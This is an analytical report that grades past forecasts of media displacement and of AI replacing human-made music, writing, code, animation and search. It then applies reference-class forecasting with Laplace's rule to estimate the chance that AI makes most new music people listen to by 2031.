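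### Fixed costs and advertising

A medium's profits can collapse even when it loses customers slowly. For example, a newspaper might have 100,000 subscribers who each bring in $100 a year from subscriptions and advertising. Its newsroom, presses and offices cost $6 million a year however many copies it sells, and each subscriber costs another $30 a year in paper and delivery, which leaves a profit of $1 million. If the newspaper loses 10% of its subscribers, its profit falls by 70%, to $300,000, and if it loses 15%, it runs at a loss.

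Meyer and Cole both used this kind of reasoning to forecast that newspapers would collapse long before they lost their last reader. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out publishers' ability to raise prices and cut costs, which is why the industry has lost three-quarters of its jobs since 2005 but only 39% of its titles. Individual papers can close abruptly, but the country has steadily lost about 150 a year because papers reach the point of closing at different times.

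The damage was worse because advertisers left before readers did. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell by 63% between 2005 and 2016, from $49 billion to $18 billion, while weekday circulation in 2016 was still more than 55% of its 2004 level. Advertisers had been paying to reach people who wanted a car, a flat or a job, and websites could reach those people for less money. Anyone looking only at circulation would have missed the more serious loss. Books carry almost no advertising, so publishers keep nearly all their revenue if they keep their readers.

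Television also depends on advertising, so arguments over how its audience is measured are bitter. A MediaPost column, *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026), accuses Nielsen of knowingly exaggerating streaming's lead during the "upfront", the season when networks sell much of the coming year's advertising. If advertisers believed inflated figures, they could leave linear television sooner than its viewers do. But the disputed figures are monthly shares of viewing, separate from the ratings Nielsen supplies for selling advertising. Nielsen had already corrected those ratings in February, so the effect on spending is probably smaller than the columnist fears.

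### When displacement is fast and complete

The cases suggest five conditions that make displacement faster and more complete. These conditions come from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

- The new product does the whole job without using the old one. A recorded score replaced everything that musicians did in an ordinary cinema, whereas word processors went on producing documents for people to print.
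- Whoever decides to switch saves a lot of money by doing so. A large cinema could recover the cost of sound equipment from its musicians' wages in about 17 weeks. Book buyers had no such reason when a bestseller's e-book cost more than its paperback.
- Most customers use the old product in the same way. Families took similar snapshots and could all do so with a digital camera. Book buyers wanted everything from romances to picture books, and only some of these worked well on an e-reader.
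- The old medium has nowhere else to go. Radio moved to the kitchen and the car, where people could not easily watch television. The mass-market paperback had little to offer except a low price, and lost its buyers once e-books were cheap too.
- The old medium depends on income that can leave without its audience. Newspapers lost their advertisers first and had to cut the product that their remaining readers were paying for.

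These conditions can change during the period a forecast covers. In 1975 paper met none of the conditions for rapid displacement, but by the 2000s screens could do much more of what paper was used for. Printed newspapers met the last condition but not the third, because some older readers did not want to read on a phone, and the newspapers' decline has been severe but not complete.

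## Forecasts about AI and human-made work that have come due

The first dated forecasts about AI replacing human-made work have now come due. The best-known ones predicted fast displacement, and the three that are clear enough to grade have failed or probably failed. AI researchers surveyed in 2016, however, expected AI to take longer than it did on some tasks. AI could write a good school essay, for example, almost three years before the date they gave. The researchers estimated when AI would be able to do a job, while most of the best-known forecasts were about how much of the job it would take over.

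### The internet that was to be 90% synthetic

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *Facing Reality*, a report on deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video and sound). It reported an estimate by "experts" that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be" synthetic by 2026. Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted the sentence correctly, but under the headline "90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026".

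Europol's original wording can't be scored, because any share from nothing to 90% is consistent with "as much as" and "may be". Europol didn't write the headline version, which could be scored. It also defined synthetic media as anything "generated or manipulated" with AI. On a strict reading, that includes every photograph that a phone has sharpened automatically, so the total might be very high even if AI had replaced no photographers.

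Nobody measures the whole internet, but the marketing firm Graphite has measured written articles. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), it ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector. The share written by AI passed half in November 2024 and stayed close to that level until the data ended in May 2025. It may have risen since, but it was far below 90%. Graphite also found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results.

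### Half of new songs and a few per cent of listening

The gap is wider in music, where the French streaming service Deezer has been detecting AI-generated tracks since early 2025. In January 2026 it received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of all new music, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. By June the daily number had reached 90,000 at its peak, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads for the first time.

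These figures imply that people were uploading almost as much music in June as in January. If 60,000 AI tracks were 39% of the total in January, there were about 94,000 other tracks. If 90,000 were just over half in June, there were slightly fewer than 90,000 others. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a monthly average and the other a peak, but nearly all of the change in AI's share came from additional AI tracks.

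Listening to AI music has not kept pace with uploads. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts AI's share of Deezer's streams at 1% to 3% in October, the same range as in January, although daily AI uploads had risen by half. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, probably played by bots to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. If the 85% still holds, real listening to AI music is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. In July Deezer said it would start deleting AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months.

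The difference matters for musicians' pay because Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties by each artist's share of total streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. An AI track therefore reduces other musicians' royalties only when a person or bot plays it.

Deezer's listening figures may be too low to represent other services, because it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its own playlists. Its new customers give some idea of what happens elsewhere. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries published with that figure, 74% of people who stream music thought they had none. The 57% includes anyone with a single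 AI track, just as Pew's survey counted anyone who read one e-book a year as an e-book reader, so it shows how many people AI music has reached but very little about how much they play it.

Deezer also sells its detection software, so it has a reason to stress how much AI music is arriving. It has no such reason to report that hardly anyone listens to it, so that finding is easier to trust. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that almost 40% of the music released in July 2026 "used AI". That sounds like a broader category than "fully AI-generated", yet the figure is lower than Deezer's, probably because the two estimates cover different catalogues or use different detectors.

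### Amodei's 90% of code

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the boldest of these forecasts, with the shortest deadline. On 10 March 2025 he said that in three to six months the world would be at the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). That forecast was due by 10 September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI was writing essentially all of the code, but this is too hedged to score.

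Amodei did not say whose code he meant. His phrase "a world where" suggests the whole industry, and if he meant that, he was wrong. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI suggestions had a part in well over 30% of the company's new code. With a leading technology company at that level, the industry could hardly have reached 90% five months later. In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If so, the forecast was right for those companies, or about a month late. However, Anthropic sells the model that wrote the code, and nobody independent measured the share.

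By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. In the rest of the industry, its share may have been above 90% or well below it. Because there is no count, the broad reading of the forecast keeps its rating of "wrong extent", the same rating as PwC's forecast of 26% for electronic books.

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". That is a small error for the several years of progress he was discussing, but it would be two to four times the length of a six-month forecast.

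Amodei's 90% forecast was about code, although people often cite it as a forecast about programmers' jobs. In the same answer, he said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it, how to make it work with other people's code and whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they still did those tasks. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but gave no date.

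The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang have since measured how much extra software comes from extra code. According to MIT Sloan's account of their study, from September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. The tasks on Amodei's list are one likely reason, because a team that writes code three times as fast still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

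| Work | What AI has done to production | What people use |
|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer, 2026 | Over half of new tracks at the peak | 1% to 3% of streams, most of them probably fraudulent |
| English-language web articles, 2025 | About half of new articles | 14% of articles ranking in Google's results |
| Software | Coding activity up by as much as 180% | Releases up 30%, with no matching rise in downloads |

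Cheap production alone doesn't cause displacement, though displacement could still follow. Word processors multiplied the number of documents in the 1980s but didn't give people more time to read them. A forecaster who looked only at the middle column would miss this and conclude that displacement was well under way.

### Katzenberg's tenth

Film has no measure of AI's share like Deezer's, and the main forecast to have come due is about labour. On a panel in Singapore on 9 November 2023, Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, said that a world-class animated film took 500 artists five years in "the good old days", and that he did not think it would take 10% of that "three years from now". Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* has the fullest version of his remarks.

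Katzenberg's old figure comes to 2,500 artist-years, so a tenth would be 250. The headlines changed the claim again. In Cartoon Brew's, both labour and production time fall by 90%. If that means a tenth of the artists working for a tenth of the time, the film would need 50 people for six months, or 25 artist-years, which is 1% of the original. Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023) is about cost, which also depends on what the remaining artists earn and what the computing costs.

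The forecast's three-year period ended on 9 November 2026. No animated film of that standard is known to have been made with only 250 artist-years of work. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* also reports several executives saying that AI output was "not yet at a quality level to drive meaningful disruption". The most likely grade is therefore "wrong extent".

One defence of Katzenberg's forecast is that animated films take years to make, so most of those reaching cinemas in 2026 began production before or soon after he spoke. If he meant a film that starts production in November 2026, the forecast can't be tested until such a film is finished, which on the most literal reading would be in May 2027.

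### Jobs in entertainment

Two months after Katzenberg's forecast, the consulting firm CVL Economics published *Future Unscripted* (2024), based on a survey of 300 executives, managers and producers in the entertainment industry. The report estimated that AI would disrupt 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. Of these, 118,500 were in film, television and animation. That was 21.4% of the jobs in those fields, which implies a workforce of about 554,000.

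Two summaries of the forecast define a disrupted job differently. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), a job is disrupted when a significant number of its tasks are "consolidated, replaced or eliminated". The Animation Guild, the union that commissioned the study with other artists' groups, says enough tasks are affected for the jobs themselves to be consolidated, replaced or eliminated. By the newspaper's definition, the 118,500 could include an animator who keeps the job but lets software draw the frames between the main poses. By the union's definition, an animator counted in that total may be out of work.

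No statistical agency counts tasks, so the first version can't be graded. The second could in principle be checked against employment figures, but McKinsey notes that entertainment jobs were already declining as AI arrived, so a fall in the total would not show how much of the decline AI had caused. The same difficulty arose with cinema musicians in the Depression. This report therefore does not score CVL's forecast. The Guild also had reason to welcome the forecast, since a large number helps a union that wants limits on AI. Weber, of the musicians' union, had instead tried to reassure his members.

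The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoided the problem in 1931 by comparing different kinds of cinema. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, made a similar comparison for writers. It used records from Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, to compare occupations that ChatGPT could help with, such as copy-editing and other writing, with occupations it could not. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers in the exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than they otherwise would have. A strong record on the site did not reduce these losses, and the best freelancers may have lost more.

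A 5% loss of earnings within months is real displacement, though far less than the bold forecasts described. The result applies to the AI of 2022 and 2023 and to people hired one task at a time, whom clients can stop using without dismissing anyone. The effect may no longer be so small, and it may be different for salaried writers.

### Search

In February 2024 the research firm Gartner forecast that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* found this aggressive at the time, because Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine a year earlier and gained hardly any users.

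Gartner gave an end date for the 25% fall but no starting year, though it presumably meant 2024. What counts as a traditional search is also no longer clear, since Google now often puts an AI-written answer above its list of links. If searches with such answers count as AI searches, traditional searches may well have fallen by a quarter.

Otherwise Gartner's forecast has probably failed, and the best evidence comes from Gartner itself. In January 2026 it published a survey of 377 American consumers, only about a third of whom thought chatbots were as good as search engines for learning something new (Gartner, 2026). Gartner concluded that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels" and were mostly an addition to them. The survey did not measure how many searches people made, so the grade of "wrong extent" is provisional.

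Steady search use does not protect publishers' traffic, because a reader can search as often as before, read the AI summary and never click on a link. This is probably one reason American newspapers' websites have lost so many page views. Gartner was trying to warn companies that depend on visitors from search engines, and many of them lost those visitors even though people kept searching.

### What AI researchers expected of AI

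The best source on forecasts that underestimated AI is a series of surveys that the researcher Katja Grace has led since 2016. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible for AI (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The dates below are those by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance that the task would be feasible.

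| Task | 2016 survey | Later surveys |
|---|---|---|
| History essay that would earn high grades at school | 2026 | |
| Song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a given artist | 2027 | 2028 or earlier (2023) |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier (2023) |
| Novel or story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 2049 | 2034 (2019), 2033 or earlier (2023) |

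The 2019 date comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. It gives their earlier date for the bestseller as 2059, but the original table has 33 years from 2016, or 2049, so the respondents brought the date forward by 15 years, not 25. The 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers. It lists the tasks expected to take more than ten years, and neither the hit song nor the bestseller is among them, so both appear as "2033 or earlier".

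AI reached the essay milestone nearly three years before the date forecast in the survey. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had earned the top grade in the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays and which American pupils take at the end of high school.

The songs probably also came a year or two earlier than forecast. In a blind test for Deezer in November 2025, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one made by humans. Random guessing would get all three songs right one time in eight, so if the test required that, listeners did worse than chance. The test falls a little short of the survey's definition, because the participants were members of the public rather than experienced listeners and none of the songs had to pass for a particular star's. The same month, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of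 country downloads. A few thousand sales are enough to top that chart, so doing so is much easier than entering the Top 40.

But the researchers were asked only whether a song would be good enough. In the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to, and respondents were told to ignore whether it would. The forecast would therefore not be wrong if a chart banned AI songs. In Deezer's latest survey, 60% of listeners wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the major charts.

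The bestseller forecast is the hardest to judge. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) cites a New York Times report from March 2026 that the horror novel *Shy Girl* had been cancelled over suspected use of AI. The suspicion does not prove that AI was used, and a cancelled book has no sales to test the forecast against. Still, by then it was believable that AI had written a novel that a publisher wanted, 23 years before the date the 2016 survey gave for an AI bestseller. That date, which rested on only 27 answers, already looks much too late.

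Bestseller lists might also fail to show the change if it comes. Gupta and colleagues cite a Reddit user who enjoyed "neither writing nor reading" but was "extremely addicted to ai story generators". Stories that software writes for one person have no sales figures, but they take up time that the person could spend on something else.

### The scores so far

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Slip | Grade |
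|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016: AI writes good school essays | 2026 | Achieved by March 2023 | Nearly 3 years early | Met by its date |
| Researchers, 2016: song indistinguishable from a given artist's | 2027 | Most listeners can't identify AI songs | 1 or 2 years early | Probably met |
| Researchers, 2016: AI writes a potential bestseller | 2049 | Possibly achieved already | None | Not yet due |
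| Europol's experts, 2022: up to 90% of online content "may be" synthetic | 2026 | About half of new web articles in 2025 | Not scored | Too hedged |
| Katzenberg, 2023: animated films need under a tenth of the labour | November 2026 | No such film known | Under a month overdue | Probably wrong extent |
| CVL Economics, 2024: 204,000 US jobs disrupted | 2026 | No count of affected tasks | Not scored | Too vague |
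| Gartner, 2024: traditional search down 25% | 2026 | Chatbots "far from replacing" it | Under a year overdue | Probably wrong extent |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code, across the industry | September 2025 | Not shown | Over a year overdue | Wrong extent |
| Amodei, 2025: the same, inside Anthropic | September 2025 | True by October 2025, according to Amodei | About a month at most | Met or just late |

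Two of the 27 earlier forecasts that a new medium would take over an old one's business came true on time. Adding Katzenberg's forecast, Gartner's and the broad reading of Amodei's makes it two out of 30. These three became famous because they were bold, so, like the older ones, they are not a fair sample. Amodei's and Katzenberg's deadlines were also very short for the size of the change, and a forecast that fails after six months or three years may look much better after ten. Two of the three earlier forecasts about how many people would own a new device came true. The researchers' forecasts belong with those three because they also leave open what happens to the older product.

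## Using the record to forecast how far AI will replace human-made work

Forecasts about AI are too recent to have a usable success rate, so forecasters have to decide how much to rely on older forecasts about media. One method, reference-class forecasting, starts with the outcomes of similar past cases and then considers the details of the present one. For example, one forecast is that by 2031 AI will make most of the new recorded music people listen to. The method gives this a probability of 23% if AI is classed as another new medium, but 67% if it is classed as a machine that replaces performers.

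### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said about 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

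*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) tells this story and explains the method for planners of large construction projects. The team's first guesses were based on what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the inside view, which concentrates on the plan and its details. The expert's answer about other teams was based on the outside view. In his own account, published by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman admits that the expert's informal survey was hardly scientific, but it was still far more accurate than the team's guesses.

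The method has four steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases. It should be large enough for statistics and similar enough to the present case for the comparison to mean something.
2. Find out how those cases turned out.
3. Decide where the present case belongs among them.
4. Adjust the forecaster's own estimate towards the average of the class. The less reliable such estimates have been, the larger the adjustment.

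The first step, choosing the reference class, depends most on judgement. In *The outside view*, Collins quotes Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo, who called it "both art and science".

### Does it improve forecasts?

Conventional forecasts of construction projects could be much more accurate. In Flyvbjerg's data, railways on average cost 45% more and carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast. The passenger forecasts are more like forecasts about media than the cost forecasts are, because they also predict how many people will use something new. PwC's forecasts for e-books were also too high, and by a larger margin.

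In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of the method and found mostly favourable results. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design stage, though simpler statistical methods did better once detailed designs existed. It also brought the estimate for the Hangzhou Bay Bridge in China closer to the final cost.

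Other studies found that the method did not improve the estimates for a Danish public project costing billions of kroner, and that Iceland's road authority had little to gain from it because its existing forecasts were good enough. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones.

Nearly all this evidence concerns the cost of building things. One paper in the review concluded in 2017 that nobody had properly tested the method outside engineering. Engineers can also compare a project with hundreds of similar bridges or buildings, whereas there are only a few dozen dated forecasts about media. It is therefore reasonable to use the method for a forecast about AI, but not to expect it to be as accurate as it has been for roads.

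Forecasters of new technologies may also have no close precedents. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one study in the review recommends comparing its costs with those of other projects that were just as new and complex. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent.

### AI music as another new medium

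The music forecast is that something new will take more than half of a market by a specific date. Eleven of the earlier dated forecasts were of that kind, and two came true on time. They were the Variety contributor's forecast about television and radio, and the Kodak managers' forecast about digital cameras and film.

The raw success rate is 18%, but a rate from so few cases is unreliable. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple correction:

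probability = (hits + 1)/(cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next case by adding one success and one failure to the record. With no cases it gives 50%, and it never gives 0% or 100%, however one-sided the record. For the 11 forecasts, 2 of which were successes, it gives (2 + 1)/(11 + 2), or 23%.

Laplace's rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. If so, the true rate has a 90% chance of lying between 7% and 44%. This range is too narrow, because it treats the 11 forecasts as independent when PwC made four of them. Counting each forecaster once leaves two hits in eight cases and raises the rule's estimate to 30%.

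The time allowed also matters. The music forecast has five years to run, and none of the five majority-share forecasts with a deadline that short came true on time. Laplace's rule gives forecasts in this narrower class a 14% chance of coming true on time. But four of the five were PwC's, so that estimate mainly reflects one firm's mistake about e-books.

### AI music as a replacement for performers

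Using sound film as the only case in the class gives a very different answer. Sound film put about half of America's theatre musicians out of work within a few years, so the class has one hit in one case, and Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%.

That figure is nearly three times the first one, but it is based on very little evidence. The rule gives 50% before any cases are counted, so a single success raised it to 67% and a single failure would have lowered it to 33%. The case also came to mind because so many musicians lost their jobs, whereas a machine that replaced no performers would have left no unemployment figures to find.

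Adding more cases requires difficult decisions. Sousa's forecast about amateur musicians probably counts as a miss, because they survived recorded music. Radio stations replaced their comedies and dramas with records, but that took more than five years, and television rather than records had drawn the audience away. Someone could reasonably include both cases, one or neither.

| Reference class | Hits | Cases | Probability by Laplace's rule |
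|---|---|---|---|
| New medium takes the larger share | 2 | 11 | 23% |
| The same, counting each forecaster once | 2 | 8 | 30% |
| The same, with a deadline of five years or less | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| Machine replaces performers: cinemas only | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| The same, adding amateurs at home | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| The same, adding radio shows as well | 1 | 3 | 40% |

The first three rows count published forecasts, while the last three count events, whether or not anyone forecast them. Sound film took Weber's union by surprise, so its forecasts from before 1927 would have given no hint of it. Readers can use the success rate of forecasts to judge how much to trust a forecaster, but it doesn't measure how often displacement takes everyone by surprise.

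### Adjusting for where AI music stands now

Neither class reflects AI's present share of listening, which is tiny. Deezer puts it at 1% to 3% of streams. AI music made up more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music but less than 0.5% of listening there in April 2026, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’* reports that Apple has told record labels AI accounts for "significantly less than 1%" of plays.

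These figures cover all music, but the forecast is about new music. AI's share of new music is higher, because every AI track is recent and much of what people play is old. For example, if a quarter of streams went to new releases, and those included all the AI streams, a 2% share of all listening would be 8% of listening to new music.

One way to judge whether AI could get from there to half by the end of 2031 is to compare the yearly growth in the odds, as on a substitution curve:

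| Case | Odds multiplied each year by |
|---|---|
| Streaming on American televisions, 2021–25 | 1.2 |
| AI music, starting from 8% | 1.6 needed |
| American trade e-books, 2006–12 | 2.0 |
| AI music, starting from 2% | 2.1 needed |
| Sound equipment in American cinemas, 1927–31 | 4.9 |

The required growth is possible, since e-books grew about that fast for six years before stalling at less than a quarter of the market. But AI's share of listening on Deezer showed no clear growth during 2026. Someone who looked only at these details might put the chance of a majority by 2031 at about 10%.

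The last step is to combine this estimate with the class average. Weighting the two equally gives about 17% with the new-medium class and 39% with the cinema class. The equal weighting is a guess, because nobody has measured how accurate estimates of this kind are.

A forecast may also need adjusting if the forecaster has an interest in the outcome. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate exaggeration to win approval for a project, and in *Delusions of Success* (2013) he criticises Lovallo and Kahneman for underrating the exaggeration. None of the ten dated forecasts by sellers of a new medium came true on time, so Laplace's rule gives such a forecast an 8% chance, compared with 32% for one by an outsider. The sellers' bolder claims may explain part of that gap, but it would still be sensible to trust the music forecast less if it came from a company selling AI music software.

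### Which class fits?

The reference class can't be chosen by arithmetic. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that choosing one requires an idea of which events are similar. It says that if this choice is subjective, the outside view begins to look like "inside-views all the way down". People who disagree about AI can therefore each choose historical cases that support the view they already held.

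The case for treating AI as another medium is that production has rarely limited an art form. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music’s Big AI Test*, compares AI music with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which could produce almost unlimited astonishing clips that few people wanted to watch. Barmack argues that music is even harder for AI because fans fall in love with artists as well as songs. On this view, human musicians will adapt as radio did after television, by relying on what the new medium cannot offer. Cross adds in a November 2026 column, *The backlash against AI-generated music is picking up speed. Good*, that listeners are turning against AI music and that this bodes well for humans.

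Deezer's latest survey gives Cross some support. Wendel reports that 37% of Americans consider AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 points from a year earlier. Across the eight countries surveyed, 54% think it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement.

The main reply is that people do not always know what they are hearing, as the AI tracks in new Deezer subscribers' playlists suggest. An invented singer can also attract fans. Listening figures are also low partly because of the services' own decisions. Barmack reports that Spotify, like Deezer, plans to keep AI artists out of its recommendations. A service that promoted its own AI tracks instead might save a lot in royalties.

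The opposing case is that AI replaces the person who makes the work, whereas the e-reader only changed how people read books that novelists still wrote. AI can also write, compose, draw and program, so a worker who loses one job to it may find that it does the next one as well. Amodei argued in March 2025 that this would eventually happen in every industry.

AI also improves much faster than earlier media did. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026 the median expert on a large forecasting panel expected this figure to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. By contrast, reading a novel on an e-reader was much the same five years after the boom as during it. A forecast based on what AI could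 do in 2026 may therefore be out of date long before 2031.

This argument is good for predicting what AI will be able to do, but much weaker for predicting what people will choose. AI songs were already good enough to fool most listeners in November 2025, yet their share of listening barely changed over the following year. If quality is no longer what limits that share, improving it further won't raise the share. The argument would be stronger if AI began to offer something recordings cannot, such as music that changes to suit each listener. The number of streams might then no longer be the right measure.

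The cinema case differs from streaming in who makes the decision. Cinema owners dismissed their musicians because it saved a lot of money, and audiences, who had come for the film, had little say. A streaming subscriber pays the same for an AI song as for a human one and can skip either. But a company that needs music for a game, an advertisement or a shop is in much the same position as the cinema owner, because it pays for the music and few of its customers come for it.

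The cinema class therefore fits commissioned and background music, and the new-medium class fits music that people choose for themselves. The forecast is mostly about music people choose, so I give the new-medium class four times the weight of the cinema class, which produces 21%. Equal weights would produce 28%, so the disagreement matters less once both sides take AI's present share into account. A forecast about music in advertisements should start much nearer the cinema figure.

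### How this compares with expert forecasts

No large panel has forecast AI's share of music listening. The closest recent forecasts are about AI in general, and the most careful of these are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

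The panel's milestone is an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that it has been.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chances gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

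The music forecast for 2031 has about the same probability as the experts' milestone for 2039. The two are consistent because the milestone is much broader. AI could make every hit song in 2031 and still miss the milestone because it did tax law poorly. It could also reach the milestone while listeners kept choosing human singers, since the experts' definition covers the quality and cost of AI's work but not the demand for it.

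*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI laboratories about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median date such as 2050 doesn't show how uncertain the forecasts are.

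Forecasters have recently revised their predictions mostly towards faster AI progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how important AI would be by 2040. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, also reports slightly shorter timelines than before.

Forecasters have usually overestimated how much new media would displace established media, but AI researchers have recently underestimated what AI would be able to do. Because these errors need different corrections, someone forecasting AI's share of a market should estimate separately when AI will be able to do the work and how many people will then choose AI-made work. They should then move the date earlier and lower the estimate of how many people will choose it.

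### Writing a forecast that can be scored

The forecast "By 2031 most new recorded music that people listen to will be made by AI" has a date and a threshold, but two honest judges could still disagree about whether it came true. These rules would prevent most of the disagreements that have made earlier forecasts hard to grade.

- **Choose between production and use.** Anyone who overlooked the words "that people listen to" could have declared the forecast correct in July 2026, when Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer*, reported the surge in AI uploads.
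- **Define "made by AI".** Deezer's figures count only fully AI-generated tracks. Apple's new label applies when AI created a material part of a song, which is a much wider category. A song that a human wrote and sang but AI mixed should not count under either definition unless the forecast says so.
- **Name the source of the figures.** Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, reports that five services, including Deezer, had not labelled well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose. A forecast that relied on labels would have missed their listeners. It should also say what happens if the source changes its method, as Nielsen did for television, or stops publishing.
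- **Fix the period and the population.** A share on peak days is higher than a yearly average, and one service may not represent the rest. "New" also needs a definition, such as released within the previous twelve months.
- **Give a probability.** Wendel cites a study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, which says that nearly 25% of creators' revenues are "at risk" by 2028. Creators could lose a quarter of their income or none of it, and the statement would survive either way.
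- **Use thresholds that someone can observe.** The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is a clear thought experiment, but no company is likely to face the choice, so a judge would have to guess the answer.
- **Forecast several levels.** Separate probabilities for 10%, 25% and 50% would show whether a forecaster was slightly or wildly wrong. PwC's forecasts for e-books would have been more useful in this form.
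- **Record the reference class and the starting share.** Readers can then see how much of the probability comes from history and how much from the forecaster's own judgement, and can substitute a class they prefer.

Under these rules, the music forecast might read: "During 2031, fully AI-generated tracks will receive more than half of all non-fraudulent streams of music released in the previous twelve months, counting Deezer and Apple Music together. The result will depend on the companies' own figures, and the forecast will be void if the companies do not provide them. Probability: 20%." The companies do not publish that exact figure now, so the forecaster should ask for it before 2031. A second forecast could set a 10% threshold for AI's share of all streams on Deezer, a figure the company already reports.
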